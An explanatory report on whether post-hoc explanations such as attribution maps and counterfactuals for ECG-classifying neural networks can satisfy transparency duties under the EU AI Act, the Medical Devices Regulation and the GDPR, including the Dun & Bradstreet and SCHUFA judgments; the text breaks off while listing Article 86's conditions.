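# Can post-hoc explanations meet transparency requirements for clinical and time-series AI?

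## What is being asked, and what is a post-hoc explanation?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained AI model's output, produced afterwards by a separate procedure that leaves the model unchanged. Developers of medical AI often add such explanations to neural networks that analyze signals from the body, because nobody can follow how the many learned numbers in these networks combine into a diagnosis. The developers offer the explanations as a way to meet the transparency requirements of law and clinical practice, but whether they can meet those requirements is disputed.

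Suppose a neural network analyses a patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity from the surface of the body, and outputs "right bundle branch block". Beside the label, the screen shows the tracing with red over the stretches that supposedly mattered most to the result. The cardiologist on duty has to decide whether to believe the label, using only the colours and her own reading of the tracing. Gliner, Levy and colleagues (2025) built a tool of this kind, described in *Clinically meaningful interpretability of an AI model for ECG classification*. It lays purple marks over an image of the ECG, and the eight conditions they illustrate include right bundle branch block.

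### The recording and the diagnosis

A standard ECG uses ten wires, attached to the arms, the legs and six points on the chest. The machine uses the voltages to calculate twelve tracings, called leads, which each show the same heartbeat from a different angle. StatPearls (2026), an online medical reference, divides them into six limb leads, which cover the vertical plane, and six chest leads, V1 to V6, which cover the horizontal plane. The usual strip lasts ten seconds.

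The strip is a time series, a sequence of measurements in time order. *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* (Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues, 2022) defines a time series as a table of *m* time steps by *d* channels. Here *d* is 12, and sampling the ten-second strip 500 times a second gives an *m* of 5,000, so the network receives 60,000 numbers.

Cardiologists label the parts of a heartbeat with letters. The P wave comes first, as the upper chambers of the heart activate. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave until the lower chambers, the ventricles, begin to activate, and most of it is nearly flat. The QRS complex follows. It is the tall spike produced as the ventricles activate, and its upward peak is the R wave. The tracing then returns to a low stretch, the ST segment, and ends with the T wave as the ventricles recover.

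The electrical impulse reaches the ventricles through two bundles of fibres, the left and right bundle branches. In right bundle branch block, the right one fails to conduct. The left ventricle activates on time, but the impulse has to cross ordinary muscle to reach the right ventricle, which activates late. This delay widens the QRS complex. The criteria in StatPearls (2024) include a QRS duration of at least 120 milliseconds (80 to 100 is normal), an M-shaped double peak in leads V1 and V2, and a broad S wave (the dip after the R wave) in leads I and V6.

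Up to 11.3% of people have this finding by the age of 80, usually without symptoms, and on its own it generally needs no treatment. But in a patient with heart failure or a heart attack, it predicts higher mortality, and ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, can look much like it on the tracing. A wrong label could lead to needless tests for a healthy person or hide an emergency.

### Attribution maps and interpretable models

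The coloured picture on the cardiologist's screen is an attribution map, a post-hoc explanation that gives each part of the input a number for its importance to the output. For the strip above, the map is a second table of the same size, with one importance value for each of the 60,000 measurements. In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) colour positive values red, for stretches that counted towards the label, and negative values blue, for those that counted against it. Such a map is a "local" explanation because it concerns one patient's recording, while a "global" explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs.

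Theissler and colleagues describe post-hoc explanation with two functions. The classifier *f* turns a recording into a label, and the explainer *g* takes *f* and some data and returns an explanation. In an interpretable model, one simple or structured enough that its own workings serve as the explanation, the two are the same, *f* = *g*. A program that measured the QRS complex, looked for the double peak in V1 and V2 and applied the published criteria would be an interpretable model for right bundle branch block. A cardiologist who disagreed with it could point to the measurement that went wrong, whereas with the neural network she can only point to something *g* produced.

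In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against accepting that a model is interpretable without checking. For example, researchers on language models had treated attention weights, the internal numbers that govern how strongly a network draws on each part of its input, as a built-in explanation. Later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflected the model's reasoning at all.

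Explanations of signals are also harder to read than explanations of images. Most people can check the claim that a picture shows a rooster because of its comb, an example from Theissler and colleagues, but a time series often means little without specialist knowledge. A red patch over ECG lead V1, for instance, helps only someone who already knows how V1 should look.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

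Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually used, and plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a human expert. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the person relying on it believes it shows the model's real reasons.

A map can highlight much of what a cardiologist expects to see and still give her no information about the network. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect four heart conditions from ECGs and marked, for each condition, the part of the heartbeat that doctors should inspect under clinical guidelines. One of the maps they scored was a dummy that weighted each point by the height of the signal there, without using the network. For right bundle branch block, the dummy put 60.7% of its weight inside the guideline region,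 compared with 31.9% for a random map, because that region is the QRS complex, which is also the tallest part of the beat. For atrioventricular block, where doctors examine the low-lying PR interval, the dummy put only 12.2% of its weight inside the guideline region, compared with 34.0% for the random map.

An explanation can probably also look wrong and still be faithful to the model. Gliner and colleagues added shadows to their ECG images and found that the marks for right bundle branch block looked wrong, but the network was also classifying those images poorly. They then extended the network and trained it on shadowed images, without changing the explanation method, and the marks returned to the M-shaped complexes. The earlier marks may have looked wrong because they faithfully showed that the network was using the wrong parts of the picture, though the experiment does not settle this.

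Nobody can tell these cases apart by eye. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could see whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the parts of the input that a map marks as important and checking whether the output changes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg consider perfect faithfulness unrealistic because every explanation simplifies, so they would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model and task.

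Current ECG research does not always distinguish the two properties. *Explainable deep learning-based classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiographic signals*, a 2026 study of a disorder in which the heart has an extra conducting pathway, reports that its maps correspond closely to established electrical patterns. The study treats this as confirmation that the network located the pathway from physiologically meaningful signals. But a map that does not depend on the network can also match medical knowledge well, as the dummy did, so the conclusion needs separate evidence that the maps are faithful.

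### Four meanings of transparency

People who ask for transparency from the ECG tool may want documentation of the system, a general understanding of how the model works, an explanation of one output, or just notice that AI is in use. Legal language encourages people to conflate these requests. Recital 27 of the EU AI Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that set out the law's aims, includes traceability, explainability, notice to people who interact with AI, and information about a system's limits in a single definition of transparency (quoted in the commentary *Transparency Obligations*).

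Documentation covers what the tool is for, whose recordings it was trained on, and how often it is wrong and for which patients. Regulators want this because they have to judge a device for all the patients it will be used on. In 2024 the FDA, the US medical device regulator, agreed on a definition of transparency for machine-learning devices with its Canadian and British counterparts. The definition lists intended use, development and performance, and includes the device's logic only "when available". MedTech Dive, a trade news site, explains that "explainability" is a narrower term for a device that can describe the logic behind its output. A regulator can learn almost nothing from an attribution map of one patient's heartbeat about how often the tool is wrong in people over 80.

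A general understanding of the model matters most to its developer, who needs to find out before release whether the network has learned clinically meaningful patterns or a shortcut. *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals*, a 2022 ECG project, used heat maps to check whether labels such as right bundle branch block rested on clinical information or on spurious features of the data. Turbé and colleagues also found a possible weakness this way. They trained networks on 6,877 ECGs, 1,857 of them with right bundle branch block. The map from the method that did best overall in their tests indicated that the model relied almost entirely on one lead, whereas cardiologists consult several. Hospitals also have an interest in understanding the model, since they use it on patients. According to *Recital 72* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya,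 professional users of a high-risk system should be able to understand how it works and know its strengths and limitations.

Clinicians ask the narrower question of why a model gave this label to this patient. Gliner and colleagues attribute the slow uptake of accurate ECG classifiers to how little justification doctors receive with each result. They expect explanations in terms of familiar ECG features to build trust and help doctors catch errors. Those aims can conflict, because a map that always looks right will build trust without helping doctors catch errors. A patient who disputes a decision may want the same kind of explanation to find the step that went wrong, but probably not the same picture. PANELFIT, a European project on research ethics and data law, recommends adapting explanations to the recipient's expertise, and a coloured tracing of ECG lead V1 would mean little to most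 patients.

Often, patients first want to be told that AI is being used. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study, 28 of 42 respondents rated it important or very important that their care team tell them about every use of AI in their care. One participant wanted to know whom to contact if something went wrong. Some cared about being told when AI was used for diagnosis and monitoring, but not for appointment scheduling. In the focus groups of *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, from 2026, patient advocates and ethicists often favoured telling patients at the point of care, while physicians feared that compulsory notices would overwhelm patients and add to the paperwork. A one-line notice would meet the demand to be told about AI use without explaining anything about the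 diagnosis.

An attribution map answers the clinician's question most directly, and a developer can use many maps together to study the model as a whole. Maps don't replace the documentation or the notice. Busuioc et al. (2023), in *Reclaiming transparency*, argue that the debate over AI regulation has nonetheless let explanations take the place of transparency. They worry that the provider, the company that develops and markets the system, shapes what outsiders see, and that nobody outside checks whether its account is accurate. That worry has some force for ECGs. Turbé and colleagues got four markedly different maps when they applied four attribution methods to the same network, so whoever chooses the method also determines what the map shows.

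### The two opposed claims

Turbé and colleagues write that post-hoc interpretability is "seen as a key to meet recent regulatory requirements", citing a European Commission document from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the AI Act. They reason that people who know which features a network used to classify a recording can judge how reliable the classification is, compare it with medical knowledge and notice biases that might cause failures in real use. They add that someone must first measure how accurate the explanation method is.

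Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of supporting contestation. To contest a decision, a person has to examine the reasoning behind it and challenge a specific point. LIME and SHAP, two widely used post-hoc methods, produce explanations from a different system with a different logic, so on this argument the person can only challenge an approximation of the model. Leonelli's alternative, "glassbox AI", does the reasoning in a Bayesian network, an explicit diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them, in which a person could dispute a single item. The paper is about large language models in public institutions, and its worked example is a welfare benefits claim. It includes healthcare among its intended settings, but an ECG classifier is a rather different kind of system from a large language model.

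Turbé and colleagues are concerned with showing which parts of a signal drove a prediction, and Leonelli with giving someone the means to challenge it. The two claims conflict only if the law requires the means to challenge a prediction, and Leonelli believes the AI Act does so, at least implicitly.

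## What does EU product law require a medical AI system to make clear?

For medical devices, the AI Act works as product law, and knowing this helps in judging Leonelli's reading of it. Its duties fall mainly on the company that sells the device. They cover what the company must build in, write down and hand over before a hospital starts using the device.

An AI medical device in the EU is subject to both medical device law and the AI Act. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) covers medical devices, including software, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) covers tests on samples such as blood or tissue. The AI Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer, which here is the hospital that uses the system. Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, tells device companies to read "manufacturer" in the MDR and IVDR as "provider" in the AI Act, so the manufacturer also has the provider's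 duties.

The medical device rules apply now. The AI Act's duties for high-risk devices start on 2 August 2028, but EU legislators are negotiating a change that could exempt medical devices from most of these duties.

### How a device becomes a high-risk system

The AI Act's full set of duties applies only to high-risk AI systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and that law requires an independent body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

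Taylor Wessing, a law firm, notes that Section A of Annex I includes the MDR and the IVDR, and that the vast majority of AI devices need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The main exception is a narrow group of devices that companies may certify themselves, such as certain class I devices. Most AI devices fall outside this group because Rule 11 of the MDR places software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, and all devices in those classes need a notified body. Software that monitors vital signs belongs to class IIb if a change in them could put the patient in immediate danger. An ECG classifier and an alarm model in intensive care would therefore both be high-risk.

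Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI that serves only convenience, service efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A feature that sorts an ECG machine's recordings by date could therefore fall outside the high-risk category, but a classifier sold as diagnostic software could not, because it is the product itself.

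Article 43(3) of the AI Act makes the Act's requirements part of the assessment that a notified body already carries out under the MDR, so the company does not go through a second one. The notified body's assessors will probably be the first people outside the company to decide whether the device is transparent enough.

### What the provider must tell the hospital

Article 13(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (quoted in Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*). Article 13(2) also requires them to supply instructions for use containing information that is concise, complete, correct, clear and understandable to deployers.

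Article 13(3) lists what the instructions must contain. Point (b) has seven items on the system's characteristics, capabilities and limits. The last column below gives invented examples for the ECG classifier.

| Item | What the instructions must give | Condition | Possible entry for an ECG classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) | Intended purpose | None | Detects bundle branch block in adults from a 12-lead ECG |
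| (ii) | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and circumstances that may affect them | None | Share of cases found and share of false alarms, with figures for noisy recordings |
| (iii) | Foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | None | Swapped electrodes can produce a false label |
| (iv) | The system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output | "Where applicable" | The screen colours parts of the tracing, using a named attribution method |
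| (v) | Performance for specific groups of people | "When appropriate" | Accuracy in patients over 80 |
| (vi) | Specifications for the input data, or other relevant information about the training and test data | "When appropriate" | Required sampling rate, and the hospitals that supplied the recordings |
| (vii) | Information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately | "Where applicable" | What a score of 0.83 means, and the score above which the label appears |

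Only item (iv) mentions explaining an output. It covers the system's capabilities and characteristics "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output". The provider meets this item by describing what the tool can do, in a document that is the same for every patient. The document can't explain an individual patient's result, but the provider can use it to tell the cardiologist that an explanation will appear on the screen and how the software produces it.

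Item (vii) is about interpreting the output, which may require much less than explaining how the system produced it. Suppose the classifier reports right bundle branch block with a score of 0.83. The cardiologist needs to know whether 0.83 is a probability, how often the label is right at that score, and whether that accuracy holds for patients like hers. She can learn all of this from a page of test results, without knowing how the network processed the tracing.

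The Act does not define "where applicable". It could mean "if the system has this ability", in which case a provider whose tool outputs only a label would have nothing to report under item (iv). It could also mean "if users need this for the intended purpose", in which case a provider could not avoid the item by leaving out the explanation feature. The first reading seems more natural for item (iv), which describes abilities the system has, but it suits item (vii) less well because almost every diagnostic output needs some interpretation. The general duty in Article 13(1) has no such condition, so a provider with nothing to declare under item (iv) still has to show that hospitals can interpret the output.

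Article 13(3) also requires the instructions to describe human oversight measures, including any technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. A provider who offers an attribution map for this purpose must therefore describe it in the instructions.

### Human oversight

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must reach the deployer in a form that enables the overseers to do the following:

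- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

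The provider must supply a system that the hospital's staff can oversee. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and use the system according to its instructions.

An attribution map is one of the interpretation tools Article 14 covers, but the Act mentions such tools only as an example and refers to those "available", so it does not require the provider to build one. The duty to enable overrides is a stronger argument for explaining single outputs. A cardiologist overrides the classifier for one patient, and the average error rate gives her little help in deciding whether that patient's label is wrong. For bundle branch block, she can measure the QRS complex herself. But if a model forecasts that an intensive-care patient will deteriorate within six hours, the chart may contain nothing she can check the forecast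 against.

The duty on automation bias complicates the case for maps, because a map added to help doctors interpret the output might also lead them to accept more wrong labels. The map would then help with one item on the list but make another harder to meet. A provider who had tested only whether doctors liked the map would not know this.

Since July 2026, Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, has required providers and deployers to take measures to help develop their staff's knowledge of AI, considering the context of use and the people affected. They don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Article 4 does not mention explanations, but a hospital that uses attribution maps would have good reason to cover them in its training.

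### Documentation for regulators

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the device goes on sale and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and contain at least the elements in Annex IV. The provider must make it available to the national authorities and the notified body, but the article gives hospitals and patients no right to see it. For devices, Article 11(2) lets the provider combine it with the MDR documentation in one file. The 2026 amendments allow small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, to use a simplified form.

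Annex IV requires the provider to describe how the model works in general, including the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices, what the system optimises for, and the relevance of the different parameters. The provider must also include an assessment of the technical measures needed to help deployers interpret outputs. No item requires the provider to explain an individual output.

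Annex IV's testing requirements could still matter a great deal for attribution maps. The provider must document how it tested the system, including the metrics used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 13. If a provider relies on a map to show that doctors can interpret the output, a notified body would have grounds to ask how the provider tested the map. The Act does not mention faithfulness or set a threshold for it, so it is unclear how strictly assessors will examine that testing.

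### Does Article 13 require an explanation of each output?

Leonelli comes closest to supporting a requirement to explain individual outputs, arguing that people need reasoning they can inspect in each case to contest decisions. Some of the AI Act's wording is consistent with this, since doctors interpret outputs one at a time and, under Article 14, they should be able to reject a single output.

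Leonelli is concerned with the person who contests a decision, but Article 13 protects the deployer. The legislators gave the person affected a separate right to an explanation in Article 86, which is worded quite differently. The drafting history also counts against a general duty to explain each case. In its June 2023 negotiating position, the European Parliament wanted providers to use all available state-of-the-art technical means to make outputs interpretable, and wanted users to understand a system well enough to explain its decisions to the people affected. The final Article 13 contains neither clause.

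According to Fimea's summary for device companies, Article 13 requires clear user instructions, information on the system's features, limits and operating logic, and "documentation that supports the explainability of decisions". A provider could take this emphasis on written information to mean that good instructions and performance data are enough, although Fimea does not say so and the last item is vague. Article 13(3) supports the provider's reading because everything it lists can be put in a document. Recital 72 also supports it, since it describes instructions for use as the means of informing deployers.

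But if a manual were always enough, the separate design duty in Article 13(1) would be redundant. A hospital could have complete and correct instructions and still be unable to interpret a system's output, for example if the meaning of a risk score shifts between groups of patients in ways the provider can't describe.

Günther and colleagues, who are machine-learning researchers, argue that Article 13 is meant throughout to help deployers understand what the system can do and the limits of its performance, and they count usable explanations among its aims. If they are right, the duty varies with what the user needs. Article 13(1) itself requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", and under Recital 72, providers should consider the needs and foreseeable knowledge of the deployers they sell to.

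This seems to me the reading that best fits the whole text, though it gives a provider less certainty than the alternatives.

A cardiologist can check the bundle branch block classifier's label against the tracing, so performance figures and a clear account of the score may be sufficient. She may need some indication of what drove the six-hour forecast in intensive care before she can use it sensibly. Courts will not decide what Article 13 requires here soon, because it does not apply to any high-risk system before December 2027.

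An attribution map is then one possible way to meet the duty, but displaying one does little to show that the duty has been met. Günther and colleagues point out that reading the output of common explanation methods correctly takes expert knowledge, and they propose that providers attach instructions to every explanation. A doctor would need such instructions to use a display of SHAP values, which assign each input a share of the prediction.

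Article 13(2) may also limit what a provider can claim about a map, because it requires the information in the instructions to be correct. If the provider tells doctors in the instructions that the network relied on the coloured stretches, that statement is true only if the map is faithful. A provider without evidence of faithfulness would be safer describing how the software computes the colours and warning doctors not to treat them as the network's reasons. Doctors would probably find a map with that warning less useful.

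### What the device regulations already require

The MDR has no rules specific to AI, but it already requires much of what Article 13 of the AI Act lists. Annex I of the MDR requires manufacturers to supply instructions covering the device's intended purpose, performance and remaining risks, and whatever the user needs to know to use it properly. The instructions must suit the training and knowledge of the intended users. Manufacturers must also give the notified body technical documentation. According to Fimea's summary, the documentation for software includes detailed descriptions of its architecture and data processing. Fimea calls the AI Act's transparency and oversight duties "complementary" to the MDR's requirements.

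Article 7 of the MDR is perhaps the most relevant rule for attribution maps today. It prohibits manufacturers from misleading users or patients by claiming functions or properties that a device does not have, whether in text or pictures, in labels, instructions or advertising. A company arguably breaks this rule if it advertises a map as showing why the network reached its diagnosis when the map does not show this. However, the MDR does not require the company to provide a map or any other explanation of an individual result.

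MDCG 2025-6 is guidance for companies that have to follow both laws. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national device authorities, issued it jointly with the AI Board, its counterpart under the AI Act. Fimea recommends the guidance for practical advice on combining the two sets of documentation in one technical file. It is not binding, and it dates from 2025, before the amendments that moved the deadline for devices.

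### The missing standard

Most providers will want a standard to follow. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing harmonised standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request. Their draft on transparency, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and human oversight. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, regulators presume that a system that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. A transparency standard could therefore settle much of the dispute over Article 13 in practice by specifying what instructions must contain and when a system needs to explain individual outputs.

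In October 2026, Günther and colleagues described the standards as still in development. The legislators had given delays in standards and in national assessment arrangements as a reason for amending the Act, saying that these made compliance more burdensome than expected (Recital 2, Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The amended Act also requires the Commission to request standards that would help companies comply with both the AI Act and laws such as the MDR. Until a standard exists, each provider has to make its own case to the notified body, and two notified bodies might well judge the same attribution map differently.

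### What the 2026 amendments changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the start of the high-risk duties for devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 but did not change the basic requirements of Articles 13 and 14.

The duties do not apply to devices on sale before the new date unless their design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore buy an ECG classifier in 2027 and use it for years without Article 13 ever applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, which could matter a good deal for public hospitals if they count as public authorities for this purpose.

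The amendments also let the Commission limit individual duties for devices, including those in Articles 11, 13 and 14, but only where a law such as the MDR already gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems, duties and conditions in delegated acts, which are detailed rules that take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. It must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on avoiding duplication between the two sets of rules.

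The Commission could most easily justify limits where the two laws plainly overlap, such as on a device's intended purpose and performance. Limits on item (iv) of Article 13(3)(b) or the duty on automation bias would be harder to justify, because the MDR has no explicit equivalent of either. Taylor Wessing stresses that companies have to plan for both laws in full until the Commission adopts such limits.

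### The revision that could take devices out

During the negotiations over these amendments, industry associations asked for a single route to market under the MDR and IVDR, and the Parliament proposed moving both regulations from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The final compromise moved machinery to Section B but kept the MDR and IVDR in Section A.

Under Article 2(2), only a few of the AI Act's provisions apply to products under Section B, and Articles 11, 13 and 14 are not among them. After the move, a device would still count as high-risk, but a notified body would no longer check it against those articles. Any comparable duty would have to come from the device rules.

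MedTech Europe, an industry association, supports the move in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*. It argues that a company selling AI for continuous glucose monitoring can't separate the risk of the AI from the risk of the device, so it makes sense to manage both under the device rules, and it denies that this would reduce oversight. Health Action International, a campaign group, opposes the move in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026). It warns that devices would keep the high-risk label without meaningful high-risk obligations, and that copying the AI Act's requirements into the device regulations would not close the gap. On transparency, the campaigners have a point as long as the MDR lacks its own version of Articles 13 and 14. If legislators added equivalent duties to the MDR, the association's argument would be much stronger.

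A separate proposal to revise the MDR and IVDR, COM(2025) 1023, which the Commission published on 16 December 2025, has reopened the question. Its full title, as given by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), mentions an amendment to the list of laws in Annex I of the AI Act. Taylor Wessing explains that the proposal would make the device regulations the main framework for AI devices. The AI Act would apply to these devices only to a limited extent, and notified bodies would handle AI-specific requirements within the ordinary device assessment.

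The Parliament's public health committee has approved a version of the proposal that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026) reports that health ministers in the Council agreed on a compromise on 8 December.

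TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the German association of testing organisations on the same day, welcomed progress on the reform but warned of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and lower requirements for AI. The association's members have a commercial interest in independent testing, but the warning may still be right. The Council and the Parliament must agree on a common text before the revision can become law. If that text moves devices to Section B and takes effect before 2 August 2028, Articles 11, 13 and 14 will never apply directly to most AI devices, and what providers must explain will depend on what replaces those articles in the revised device rules.

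## What explanation is a patient entitled to in the EU?

EU law gives people a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, and under Article 86 of the AI Act. Under both, the patient would normally ask the hospital. The provider's duties under Articles 11, 13 and 14 of the AI Act don't give patients any rights they can claim.

Neither right fits an ordinary diagnosis well. The GDPR right is fairly generous, but it covers only automated decisions, and a diagnosis a doctor has properly checked is probably not one. Article 86 covers decisions people make with the help of AI, but only for a list of uses that seems to leave out most diagnostic devices.

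### The GDPR right

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

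The rules for health data are stricter. Under Article 22(4), a hospital can base such a decision on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in both cases.

Article 15(1)(h) also gives anyone subject to such a decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to be told the decision's significance and expected consequences. The quoted phrase could mean a general description of the system or an explanation of one result. Only Recital 71, which is not binding, mentions an explanation of the decision reached.

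### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since settled much of this. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency cited trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Vienna court that referred the case said the information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

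An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed, among other things, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the agency's account. The CJEU instead held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result. The organisation must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. It must do this even if the system is complex.

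Under this approach, neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either one. The judges reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. Even if a hospital gave a patient all 10 million of the network's learned numbers, it would not have explained the decision.

For profiling of this kind, the CJEU added that the national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, though the CJEU did not require one. Researchers call such an account a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar input for which the model gives a different output.

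Trade secrets can limit what the person receives, but the organisation can't decide that limit for itself. It must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case. An Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

### Would a map or a counterfactual be enough?

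The judgment does not discuss attribution maps, but the words "actually applied" make faithfulness part of the legal standard. If a map highlighted the QRS complex when the network had relied on electrical noise from one hospital's machines, it would describe a procedure that nobody applied to the patient's data. CK made much the same complaint about the explanation she received.

Even a faithful map shows only where the important measurements are, not what about them mattered, so the patient can't tell whether the network responded to the width of the spike or its height. It also adds little about which personal data the hospital used, since the classifier's only input is the ECG. A map would help more if the model also used age, medication and blood results. Most patients also couldn't interpret the map, so it would probably fail the Court's test on its own, though it might support a written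 explanation if the hospital had evidence that the map was faithful.

A counterfactual is closer to what the Court described. The hospital might tell the patient that the software would not have reported a block if his QRS complex had lasted 95 milliseconds instead of 130. This statement has an advantage over a map because anyone with access to the model can alter the recording, rerun the model and see whether the label changes.

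But CK's score was based on facts such as her date of birth and address, while an ECG consists of 60,000 voltages. The smallest change that flips the label may be many tiny, scattered adjustments that mean nothing to a cardiologist, let alone the patient. The provider would have to restrict the search to changes that doctors recognise, such as a narrower QRS complex, and might then miss what the network was using. Günther and colleagues also show that a formally correct counterfactual can mislead people, because a slight further change in the input may flip the result back.

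A loan applicant can act on an explanation by saving more money and applying again, but a patient can't change the width of his QRS complex at will. He could use the explanation to notice that the recording belonged to someone else. To contest the diagnosis itself, he would probably do better with a second cardiologist, and Article 22(3) may already give him a right to human intervention.

The judgment gives much firmer support than Article 13 of the AI Act to Leonelli's argument that people need something they can contest. It does not support the further claim that post-hoc methods can never provide this, because the Court was willing to accept a simple account of how changes in the data affect the result.

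### What if a doctor signs off the result?

All of this matters only if there is an automated decision. The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors behind the score and their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

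The Court set out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. It held that calculating the score could itself be the decision. The software produced the score automatically, and lenders drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court, a bank would refuse a loan in almost all cases if the score was too low. Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would have owed OQ no explanation, and the bank would generally not have had the information to give one.

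According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. A hospital case would probably also depend on evidence of what the staff do.

If a cardiologist reads the tracing and reaches her own view, the classifier does not determine the diagnosis and Article 22 does not apply. If a doctor on a night shift confirms every label within two seconds, the confirmation adds very little, and a court might well treat the label as the decision. The law is unclear for cases between these two. A high rate of agreement doesn't show whether the doctor or the classifier is making the decision, since a careful cardiologist and an accurate classifier will also agree nearly all the time. The rate at which doctors accept wrong labels would be more informative.

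In SCHUFA, one company produced the score and a bank acted on it, whereas a hospital runs the classifier itself and holds the patient's records. This difference weakens the argument about a gap in protection. But the hospital may know as little about how the network works as the bank knew about the score.

The CJEU reads Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, so a hospital whose doctors approve the classifier's output without real review would need explicit consent or a suitable law to use it this way. This gives the hospital a strong reason to make the doctor's review genuine. But a map that helps the doctor judge for herself also helps to take the case outside Article 22, and the patient then loses his right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h).

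In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to turn the right into a list of situations in which organisations may take solely automated decisions. The new wording would not specify how much a doctor has to do before a decision stops being solely automated.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 has no requirement that the decision be solely automated, so a doctor's signature does not defeat it. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the Commission's online version, a person has the right if:

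- the deployer took a decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than the critical infrastructure systems in point 2;
- the decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way;
- the person considers that this has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights.

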